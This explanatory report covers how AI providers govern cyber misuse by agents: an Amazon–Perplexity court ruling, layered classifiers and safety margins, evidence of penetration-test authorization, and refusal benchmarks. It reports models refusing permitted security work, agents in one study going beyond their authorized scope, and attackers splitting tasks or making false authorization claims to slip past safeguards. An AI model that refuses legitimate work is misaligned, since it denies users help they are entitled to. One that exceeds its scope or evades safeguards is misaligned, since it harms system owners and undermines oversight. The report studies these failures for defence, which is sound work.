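The Ninth Circuit's decision is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's warning, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Ropes & Gray points out that the result might differ for an agent that contacts a website from its developer's servers rather than through the user's computer. Liability would then depend partly on which machine sends the request, which is odd because a shop may not care whose computer the agent is using.

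The court's reasoning is fairly reassuring about misuse. If the user is the person who accesses the computer, someone who sends an agent into a company's network is the intruder and can't blame the software. The reasoning is less reassuring for honest customers. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, asked whether Amazon could now pursue Perplexity's users. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate those users' access through its terms of service.

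Goldman saw both sides of the dispute. If every website can create legal barriers through its terms, people risk breaking rules they never knew existed. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and website owners need some power to refuse visitors so that they can keep out hostile ones. He expected owners to claim too much of that power.

Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider on August 18. It argued that website owners are entitled to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their systems, and are best placed to guard against the agents' mistakes, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on September 10, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

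According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon then changed its approach and filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers behaved. The August decision depended on that behavior, so the accusation could be important.

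The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Muse's users saw a notice that access by an unauthorized AI agent violates conditions that Amazon's customers have agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the assistant can't see people's passwords.

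Contract law might work better for Amazon. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting publicly available information from LinkedIn wasn't unauthorized access under the CFAA. But LinkedIn then won on its contract claim and obtained a permanent injunction against hiQ and $500,000 in damages.

So a user's permission can be enough to keep an agent's developer from violating the CFAA, at least in the Ninth Circuit and with a design like Comet's. The website still doesn't have to let the agent in, and the provider of the underlying model may forbid what the agent does. Anthropic prohibits using its products to circumvent other platforms' terms, so a similar shopping agent built on Claude could break Anthropic's rules even if its developer won the CFAA case.

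### What a written rule can do

Written rules are useful mainly because they let a provider act quickly. A prosecutor has to prove a crime to a jury, but Anthropic can limit or close an account when it only suspects a violation. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. This lower standard of proof also makes mistakes more likely, and OpenAI lets users appeal. Between February 2024, when it began public threat reporting, and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its usage policies. That total includes scams and influence operations as well as hacking.

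The rules also give users notice of what providers expect. A security company can read Anthropic's exception before it builds a product on Claude, and require its customers to prove that they own the systems they want to test. A developer can't easily plead ignorance, since Anthropic holds users responsible for the actions of agents they build or deploy. But attackers can also read the rules and learn what to claim to make their requests seem legitimate.

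Companies can also train their models to follow these rules, but this works better for some rules than for others. A model can recognize a request to write ransomware, but a rule against exploiting vulnerabilities without the owner's authorization depends on an agreement the model may never see. Training can still teach the model to ask whether the user has permission and to recognize when the answer makes no sense.

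Written rules give victims little help. The clinic isn't a customer and never agreed to Anthropic's policy, so it will usually have to rely on the police or a lawsuit. Either way, it must first find out who was instructing the agent.

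## How do automated safeguards decide what to block?

An automated safeguard usually has to decide within moments, without access to the agreement that distinguishes an authorized test from an intrusion. Providers therefore combine several safeguards that use different evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this approach defense in depth, in which no single mechanism protects the model perfectly but the combination makes it very difficult to misuse.

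### The layers a request passes through

The first safeguard is the model's own training. OpenAI trains its models to refuse tasks that its safety policy disallows. Agents need further training because they can do harm through their actions and then write an innocent summary. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI therefore added practice environments based on real cyber-related traffic, where the model learns to avoid risky actions as well as risky answers.

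Trained refusals can fail when a user finds the right jailbreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak attempts in tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one attempt to work.

Separate classifiers check the conversation. OpenAI scans messages in two steps. A fast classifier determines whether the content is about cybersecurity or biology. If it is, a slower model trained to reason about safety matches the response to a category in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. A question about the history of ransomware and a request to write some would both reach the slower model, which has to distinguish between them.

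Some classifiers read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. If the pattern of activations suggests that the model is about to produce something harmful, OpenAI's system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then either resumes the answer or ends it. A user can disguise the wording of a request, but has much less direct control over the activations it produces. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train a new classifier for each one.

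According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's activations) screens all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The system then combines the results from both to decide whether to block the traffic. Anthropic trained these classifiers on harmful exchanges, variations that imitate jailbreaks, and attacks generated by its automated red-teaming systems. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because they make widespread abuse possible.

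Whether a request is blocked can also depend on the account that sends it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with an additional, stricter refusal boundary, which it applies to accounts it considers higher risk. This boundary rules out most of the dual-use help that OpenAI's standard policy allows, so two people could send the same request and get different answers. Anthropic also considers the account for its Opus 5 and 5.5 models, but presents this mainly as a way to block fewer legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "a range of account trust signals" without listing them.

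An account's history provides evidence that a single request can't. But a new account has little history, and a system that wrongly rates a security professional as risky could refuse to help with their ordinary work.

Finally, providers review activity after it has happened. This is too late to stop the original request, but reviewers can use everything the account did afterwards, which sometimes reveals the request's purpose.

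### Anthropic's four categories

In July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 were meant to block. The list divides cyber activity into four categories by how much each helps attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Anthropic's reason | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; hiding from security software | Helps attackers far more than defenders | Block |
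| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; exploit development; moving through a network | Normal professional work that imitates an attack, so only context separates the two | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; dark web research; finding flaws that other models can already find | Tends toward defense | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
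| Benign | Secure coding; installing security updates; analyzing existing malware | Improves security with little or no chance of abuse | Allow |

The prohibited category includes some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practice evading security software and moving data out of a network to test whether anyone notices. It still blocks these requests because of the potential harm and because attackers often use the same techniques.

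Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block some high-risk dual-use work that Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows, so a block doesn't necessarily mean that the user has broken a rule. For example, the policy allows a penetration test with the system owner's permission, but the classifiers are meant to block the test even if the tester has a signed contract. Anthropic can't check the contract at that moment, so it blocks honest testers too, except those with verified access to a less restricted model.

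Small differences in a task can move it from one category to another. An analyst who asks Fable 5 to take a virus apart and explain how it works is making a benign request. If the virus keeps crashing and the analyst asks for help fixing it, the request becomes malware debugging, which Anthropic prohibits. The analyst may only want to watch the virus run on an isolated computer, but an attacker would also want a working virus.

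Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover web scraping, automated purchases, the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, or scams that involve no malware or other cyber element. For example, they don't cover an email that persuades a pensioner to transfer money, but a similar email that installs malware is prohibited. Separate classifiers block some of the excluded activities, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful.

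### Flaws that other models can already find

Vulnerability finding is hard to categorize because defenders need to do it constantly. For Fable 5, Anthropic tried to block only "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. It reasoned that if many models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable find it too so that someone can fix it. Blocking Fable would do little to keep the flaw from attackers, who could use another model.

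Anthropic also pointed to a long-standing view among security researchers that defenders gain more than attackers when people find flaws and disclose them responsibly. But attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or the update that fixes the flaw, so Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically.

A capability can stop counting as high-uplift as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with a hypothetical about Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have given an attacker something valuable, but a model that finds it today adds nothing because every scanner already detects it.

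This reasoning works well for a single flaw, but less well for a large search. A stronger model might find the same flaws as weaker models in a tenth of the time, or check a thousand programs while they check a hundred. Attackers would benefit from that even if a weaker model could find each flaw.

The rule is also hard to apply. A classifier often has to decide whether to allow a search for a flaw before the search has found anything, when nobody knows how well hidden the flaw is.

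In September 2026, Anthropic adopted a simpler distinction for Fable 5.1. Anyone can use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that companies usually ship to customers. Anthropic reasons that attackers often don't have the source code, so searching binaries is more commonly an offensive technique. It accepts that some people have innocent reasons to search them. For example, a hospital checking a program it bought may have only the binary.

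The current model, Fable 5.2, came out on November 9. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that strong safeguards against cyber and biological misuse allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Anthropic's help page for the Fable models, which covers 5.2, still lists exploits, malware and attack tools among the classifiers' targets. Anthropic says there that Fable will help with routine security tasks but that users should expect frequent blocks. The general division from July therefore still applies, though Anthropic said then that the details could change.

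*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If both are true, the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The drop in blocks alone wouldn't show this, because a provider can also reduce blocks by loosening its safeguards.

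### The safety margin

Every classifier makes mistakes, so a provider has to choose between blocking more harmless requests and allowing more harmful ones. Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. Only requests that look clearly safe get through, which reduces the chance of allowing a disguised harmful request.

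Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users, but accepted that so it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

Outside pressure can also affect what a provider's safeguards block. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify vulnerabilities. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same ones. It still trained a new classifier to block the technique, which meant flagging more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

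Safeguards can use a wider margin without making more mistakes overall. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, but also reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Better classifiers can explain part of this. The definition of a false positive also matters. Anthropic was counting blocks on uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", so a harmless request that it blocks on purpose might not count, even though the user loses just as much.

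When malicious requests are rare, even a good classifier can block mostly legitimate ones. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests about cybersecurity, and 1,000 of them are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate ones would block 990 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones. A stricter setting that catches 99.9% but wrongly blocks 5% would block 9 more malicious requests and 29,970 more legitimate ones.

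| Invented figures | Current setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked, out of 1,000 | 990 | 999 |
| Malicious requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Legitimate requests blocked, out of 999,000 | 19,980 | 49,950 |
| Percentage of blocks that are correct | 4.7% | 2.0% |

Under the current setting, more than 95% of blocks affect legitimate users. Legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate means many legitimate requests are blocked.

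The stricter setting catches 9 more malicious requests and blocks 29,970 more legitimate ones, or 3,330 for each extra catch. This is a very bad trade if the 9 requests would only have produced slightly better phishing emails, but it might be a good one if any of them would have helped to shut down a city's water supply. Providers therefore have to estimate how much harm the model could do, as well as measure error rates, to choose the margin.

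Lowering the chance that an attempt gets through is more worthwhile against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10%. Real attempts aren't independent, because the attacker can learn from each failure. But the provider also gets 100 chances to notice the account.

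A second check can also remove many of the false positives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a slower model reviews all 20,970 requests blocked under the current setting and confirms the block for 99% of the malicious ones but only 10% of the legitimate ones. The provider would then block about 980 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, so about a third of its blocks would be correct instead of one in twenty.

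That calculation assumes the slower model performs as well on requests the first classifier got wrong as it does on others, but it may not. Safeguards trained on the same examples can make the same mistakes. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared mistakes less likely.

### What a blocked user sees

When a safeguard blocks a request to Fable, the conversation usually continues. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that Anthropic's apps rerun a blocked cyber request on a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice about the switch and a label showing which model answered. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back.

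Users can turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can rewrite the request or send it to a weaker model.

Developers who reach Claude through the API, the interface that lets other software use the model, have to set up the switch themselves. If they don't, their software receives a refusal. An example refusal in Anthropic's developer documentation has the category label "cyber", which gives the software the reason for the refusal.

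The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, so a block can surprise the user. For example, someone might ask an agent to tidy up a folder of old documents and trigger a block because one of them contains malicious code. Checking this broadly helps against attackers who hide requests in files, but honest users won't always know what caused a block.

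Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its cyber classifiers are among its less precise ones. When a classifier blocks a request before Claude has produced any output, Anthropic charges for the request if it was blocked for biology, frontier AI development or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but not if it was blocked for cyber. Anthropic says the three categories it charges for had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026.

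Switching to Opus 4.8 limits what an attacker can gain from Fable. Anthropic found that the classifiers fired consistently across its cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 scored almost the same as Opus 4.8. It concluded that Fable 5.1 helps attackers no more than the older model does.

But attackers have already used Opus models in real intrusions, so the switch can't be the only protection. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, which can also block the rerouted request.

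Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### How capability ratings trigger stronger safeguards

Providers don't apply the same safeguards to every model. Anthropic's cyber classifiers target a narrower set of requests on Opus 5 and 5.5 than on Fable. The narrower set includes exploit generation, penetration testing and searches of compiled binaries. If a company put its strictest safeguards on every model, users would face blocks even on weak models that give attackers little help.

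OpenAI decides what to block through its Preparedness Framework, a 2023 policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. The framework has two main thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

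A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at the High level. Before settling on a final rating, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, isolated its testing environments and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

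OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on September 1, the first it had given any model, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The public version had more robust refusals, a stricter boundary for risky accounts, and monitors that could process more context. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

Evidence for the rating came partly from tests in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working exploits. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

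Irregular's results leave some doubt about how Astra would do against the best-defended systems. It still makes sense for OpenAI to use the higher rating when the evidence is mixed. If that rating is too high, legitimate users face some unnecessary blocks, but a rating that was too low could have given attackers help that nobody had prepared for.

The rating applies to an individual model rather than a whole product family. OpenAI rated the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

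Anthropic uses a different, two-tier scale. A Tier 1 model can give meaningful technical help with known attack methods but still depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model can run entire operations on its own, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to stay inside a system. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but thought it was getting closer to Tier 2, so it added further safeguards to the public version.

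These ratings don't establish that Astra is more dangerous than Mythos 5.1. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level through exploit development alone, whereas Anthropic's Tier 2 describes whole operations. Each company also wrote its own scale and made the final judgment about its own model.

### Tasks split into harmless-looking steps

All of these classifiers have trouble with a harmful task that is split into requests, none of which is harmful on its own. The 2025 espionage group and the Russian-speaking criminals in OpenAI's case study both split their work this way.

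A classifier can be right to allow each of several requests that together could be preparation for a break-in. Suppose someone asks an agent on Monday to list a company's publicly visible servers. On Wednesday, in a new conversation, they ask for a summary of a well-known flaw in a brand of login software, and on Friday they ask who works in the company's IT department. A student, a journalist or a salesperson might ask any of these questions.

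A more accurate classifier wouldn't solve this if it still evaluated each request separately. The provider could widen the safety margin to cover all three requests, but that would also block them for the student, the journalist and the salesperson.

OpenAI assesses cyber risk at the level of a whole operation or campaign. Its threat model assumes that users can combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. When an account reaches a certain level of risk, OpenAI may give it a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. Warning signs include repeated attempts to chain exploits together or to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale. OpenAI can respond by monitoring the account more closely or by moving it to stricter blocking, which affects its next request even though earlier ones got through.

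Context also makes each block more likely to be correct. In the invented example, only one request in 1,000 was malicious. Suppose the provider uses account history to find a group of accounts where one request in 10 is malicious, and applies the same classifier to them. Of every 1,000 requests from this group, it would block 99 malicious ones and 18 legitimate ones. About 85% of its blocks would be correct, compared with less than 5% before.

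The provider first has to know which requests belong to the same person. This is difficult when a business builds a product on OpenAI's API, because requests from thousands of its customers may appear to come from a single account. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier for each end user, so that it can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. An attacker can also divide the work between several accounts or providers, and then no single company might see enough of it to recognize the pattern.

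Looking at more context can make a safeguard more likely to flag some honest users. A penetration tester may spend months asking an agent to scan networks, test passwords and develop exploits, all with permission. Any one of those requests might pass as curiosity or study, but together they look much like an attacker's. OpenAI acknowledges that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" for this kind of work and may flag valuable defensive uses.

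## Why is authorized testing hard to tell from intrusion?

Even a very good safeguard can fail to distinguish a penetration tester with a signed contract from an attacker. The two can take the same steps, and the difference is an agreement that exists outside the conversation and that the user can lie about. These points hold in most cases, but each has exceptions that providers can use.

### How far the argument holds

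Testers imitate attackers, but many intruders also do things that a tester has little reason to do. The extortionist who targeted about thirty AI companies in four days couldn't plausibly have had contracts with all of them. A tester who reaches a database of identity records usually only needs to show that they could read it, so copying 300,000 records is strong evidence of theft. Concealment is weaker evidence, because red teams also hide from defenders.

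In 2025, OpenAI banned a group of Korean-language accounts, although it couldn't confirm who was behind them. Many of their requests fell into a "gray zone" of dual-use work, such as debugging software, but the accounts looked much more suspicious together. Many were active in narrow time windows, each seemed to stick to one specialty, and their activity overlapped with a campaign that the security company Trellix had linked to phishing against diplomatic missions in South Korea.

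Most of these signs appear only after many requests or many victims, and some appear only after the theft, so they are more useful against a long campaign than in the first hour of an attack on one company.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that a single request can still reveal a lot if the safeguard judges its technical content and ignores the user's stated purpose. Their experts rated requests on five properties: how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. One request was to collect files that seemed to contain passwords from a company's cloud storage and then delete the activity logs. The experts thought defenders would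 rarely need this. Three leading models refused the request with one introduction and agreed to it with another.

Judging requests by their content would make decisions more consistent, and users couldn't change the result by giving a more convincing explanation. But the content doesn't show who has permission, so an honest tester and an impostor who ask for the same thing would get the same answer.

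A rule could also be based on the target rather than on permission. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power and transportation systems, and always agree to attack obvious practice servers. Everything else, which the researchers say is most security work, would depend on context. This would limit the worst outcomes, but it would also block penetration tests that hospitals need. Agents would also have to recognize their targets, and Jones and colleagues found that agents often judged a system by its address, which doesn't always show what the system is.

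Information about a user's permissions is sometimes available. When a company runs an agent for its own staff, its systems already record who has signed in and what that person may do, and can pass this to the agent. A provider has no such record for a third party's network, and there is no general register of penetration tests. The user can upload a contract, but the agent then has only a file the user chose to share.

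An attacker can easily claim to be a security tester, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did. Probing questions might catch a careless liar, but someone who has studied a company for weeks may answer them better than a junior tester on the first day of a contract. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) examines a case where a user claims to be a model's developer and, after the model rejects the claim, asks the model to test it with questions. As the paper puts it, "A knowledgeable description of a system is not a credential." The user's answers only give the model more text from the same conversation as evidence.

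### Four testers and one login service

Suppose four requests reach an agent, each to test the login service of the same furniture retailer.

The retailer has hired the first tester to examine the service between March 2 and March 13, so she has permission when she makes her request on March 5.

On March 20 she comes back to check whether the retailer fixed a flaw she reported. She means well and the retailer might be grateful, but her contract has lapsed.

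Another tester has a current contract with the retailer, but the retailer rents its login service from an identity company, which serves hundreds of other businesses from the same computers. The retailer can let him test its own accounts and settings, but it can't authorize an attack on the identity company's computers unless its agreement with that company allows this. The tester may not know that the identity company exists.

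The last request comes from an impostor who has forged a letter with the retailer's logo and the name of its real head of security.

| Who is asking | What the model can see | What the provider can also see | What the system's owner knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester under contract | The request, a contract and the service's replies | An account with a history of security work, and perhaps a verified identity | The retailer signed the contract and expects the test |
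| Same tester, after the contract lapsed | The same, including the end date if she uploads the whole contract | The same account and history | The retailer knows the agreed dates have passed |
| Tester whose target belongs to another company | A valid contract, and perhaps signs that another company runs the service | An account with a history of security work | The retailer expects a test, but the identity company doesn't |
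| Impostor | A letter that looks like a real one | Perhaps a new account, or similar letters in the names of other companies | The retailer never agreed to a test |

The agent could take the same steps and get the same replies in all four cases. If it has the whole contract and knows today's date, it can tell when the contract has lapsed. It might also notice that another company runs the login service. But it can't detect a well-made forgery by reading it more carefully.

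A call to the retailer's real head of security would expose the impostor. In the case of the rented service, the same call would wrongly suggest that the test was authorized, because the retailer would honestly confirm that it had ordered one. The provider would have to find out that an identity company was involved and then ask that company.

Even if the provider contacts the right company, it may get a wrong answer from someone who doesn't know about the test. A company may not tell its security staff about a test because it wants to measure how quickly they respond. Those staff would see all four testers as intruders, including the one with a valid contract.

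### What each kind of evidence proves

A provider or an agent could ask for several kinds of evidence before helping with a test.

| Evidence | What it can prove | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | What the user was willing to claim | Anyone can invent one |
| Contract or letter | What the parties agreed, and for which dates | It may be forged or out of date, or the signer may have had no right to agree |
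| Control over a domain or account | That the user can change its settings now | An intruder may have taken it over, and another company may own the computers behind it |
| Published bug-bounty scope | That the owner allows certain tests by anyone who follows the rules | The program may exclude this system or method, or the rules may have changed |
| Tester's identity | Who is responsible for the work | It doesn't show permission for this target, and someone may have stolen the account |
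| Owner's confirmation | That the owner agrees to this test | It takes time, and the provider may ask the wrong person or company |

A bug-bounty scope is the easiest of these for an agent to check on its own, because the owner publishes it. The agent should read it on the owner's website, since a user could alter a pasted copy. It then has to check the planned test against the rules, including any excluded methods. This works only for organizations that run such programs, and most private contracts cover systems or methods that no public program mentions.

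Proof of control suits people who test their own systems. A provider can give the user a random code to place in the domain's settings, which a stranger normally can't do. The retailer's outside tester can't do it either, because she doesn't manage the retailer's domain. The retailer would have to place the code for her, which amounts to confirming the test as the owner.

Authorization documents look more official than a stated purpose, but they may add little assurance if nobody contacts the signer. When Jones and colleagues asked models why they had gone ahead with tests, Claude Opus 4.5 requested proof of authorization, although it had already done the work. The researchers note that a user could easily have forged that proof.

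Verifying a user's identity doesn't show whether they have permission for a particular test. The retailer's first tester is the same verified person in both requests, but has permission for only one. Identity is still often the most useful evidence for a provider, because someone who has shown a passport has more to lose by lying, and police know whom to look for if a crime follows.

Combining evidence helps only if all of it refers to the same test. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) argues that a proof of authorization must link the person, the request, the context and the policy that allows it. If the proof leaves out the person, somebody else can reuse the tester's permission. If it leaves out the request, someone could use permission to test the login service on the payroll system. Without the context, the proof may not reflect conditions such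 as the agreed dates, and without the policy, it isn't tied to the decision about what to allow.

*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes a digitally signed token that lists the systems in scope, the most intrusive actions allowed, the valid dates and the operator's identity. Before running any action, the harness checks it against the token. The token can narrow the scope during a test but never widen it.

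In the retailer's case, such a token would stop the first tester after March 13, but it wouldn't prevent testing of the rented login service if the retailer had listed it by mistake. The impostor couldn't get a token if the retailer issued it through a channel that the provider trusts. But if testers can issue their own tokens, the signature proves only that nobody has altered the tester's claim since it was made.

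### Do models make good use of stated authorization?

A model should give little weight to a claim of permission that anyone could type, and much more to permission that a trusted system has checked. Researchers have tested models with both.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused 12.2% of them, counting answers that gave only vague advice as refusals. The refusal rate was 21.8% when students mentioned having authorization or being in a competition, and 11.6% when they didn't.

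Students might have mentioned permission mainly when they were asking for something risky, which would explain the difference. Campbell and colleagues therefore removed the mention from the same requests, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that the claim itself made refusal more likely. Perhaps attackers often make the same claim, so the models had learned to associate it with attacks. These models are now very old, but the result shows that being honest about permission can make a defender's request more likely to be refused.

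*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current models on 430 tasks involving known vulnerabilities. It divided each task into three requests: to analyze the code, to build a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real, and to write a working exploit. Security experts rated how much each demonstration would help an attacker. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. Nearly all the safe requests that GPT-6 Astra refused were for low-risk demonstrations, and it refused only 5 of the 430 requests to analyze code.

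They then gave five models a smaller set of 50 tasks with different introductions, in which the user claimed to be doing a lab assignment, working on a company's security team, testing a client's system or running a benchmark. The introductions made little difference to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and an open-weight DeepSeek model. Claude Opus 5.5 became less helpful, accepting 53.4% of the safe requests without an introduction but between 37.0% and 50.7% with one, depending on the wording. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive, and its refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%.

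So the same claim can make one model refuse a harmless request and another help with a dangerous one. Providers' filters may explain why the claim barely affected some models, since a filter that blocks exploit writing for everyone will block it whatever the user says about a client. In the main test, filters and automatic switches to weaker models accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals.

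*CyberDualEval* also treats every request for an exploit as one that a model should refuse. A hired tester may need an exploit and have permission to use it, so a refusal that the benchmark counts as correct can still be a mistake. The refusal rates for safe requests therefore understate how much legitimate help a hired tester might be denied.

Earlier agents often erred in the other direction. Jones and colleagues gave eight models 20 tasks in settings based on real websites in critical sectors, and ran each task five times. They wanted the agent to examine its surroundings, recognize that the system was real and refuse, which happened in only 18 of the 800 runs. Six models refused at most 5% of the time, while GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time, usually without examining the site first.

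The same models sometimes refused harmless tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task in which a harmless practice page appeared under a real website's address, but it refused none of the tasks in the realistic settings. The tasks also differed in wording, so the settings alone don't explain the difference in refusals. When Jones and colleagues asked the models why they had complied, they often cited the permission described in the task, which they could not check.

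In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) told four older models that they were conducting an authorized test and ran each one 100 times against his own isolated server. None persisted in refusing. We can't tell how much the claim mattered, because Erdem didn't run the same test without it. An earlier draft reported 91 refusals by Claude Sonnet 4, but those turned out to be errors from Anthropic's overloaded servers.

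*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents act when they get permission information they can trust. It used 135 pairs of office tasks, such as sending a client's contact list to a colleague. Both tasks in a pair made the same request, but one fact changed. In some pairs, it was whether the user had permission. In others, it was whether the document asking for the action came from a verified colleague or an unverified outsider. A model passed only if it carried out the authorized request and declined the unauthorized one, so a model that always agreed or always refused would score zero.

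Without the permission information, ten models passed an average of 5.8% of the pairs, which reflects random variation because both halves of each pair looked identical to them. With it, they passed 49%, but they still failed about 37% of the authorized requests. Their most common stated reason was that the material was sensitive, even though the user was allowed to handle it. Siu and colleagues calculated that automatically blocking every unauthorized action would raise the pass rate only to 63%, because blocking doesn't correct wrongful refusals.

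These were ordinary office tasks, so the rates may not apply to penetration testing. But they suggest that better evidence would solve only part of the problem, because the model might still refuse to test the login service even after the provider confirmed the retailer's contract.

### When the agent works alone

A chatbot's user asks about one system at a time, so permission comes up with each request. An agent may start with a clear scope but then run into systems that nobody mentioned. While testing a retailer's login service, for example, it might find a password for the payroll system. Using the password would show how serious the flaw is, but the contract may not cover payroll. A human tester might stop and call the client, but an agent working overnight has to stop without an answer or decide for itself whether to use the password.

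Agents make this kind of drift more common even when trained people supervise them. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 testers by experience and let one tester in each pair use an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours, an identical practice network and the same written scope. Of the 20 testers with an agent, 15 went outside the scope at least once, taking 505 out-of-scope actions in total. Only 2 of the 20 without an agent did so, taking 8 such actions.

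Four people accounted for 87% of the 505 actions, so the total exaggerates how badly a typical tester behaved. But even excluding those four and their partners, 11 of 16 testers with an agent went out of scope, compared with 2 of 16 testers who didn't have one. The testers with agents also got further into the network, which gave them more chances to come across forbidden systems. That can't be the whole explanation, because an agent working alone took 73 out-of-scope actions without getting into any internal machines.

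An authorized test can turn into an intrusion. All 20 testers with agents began with permission, but most went on to do something it didn't cover. A provider that had checked their identities and contracts at the start would have approved all of them.

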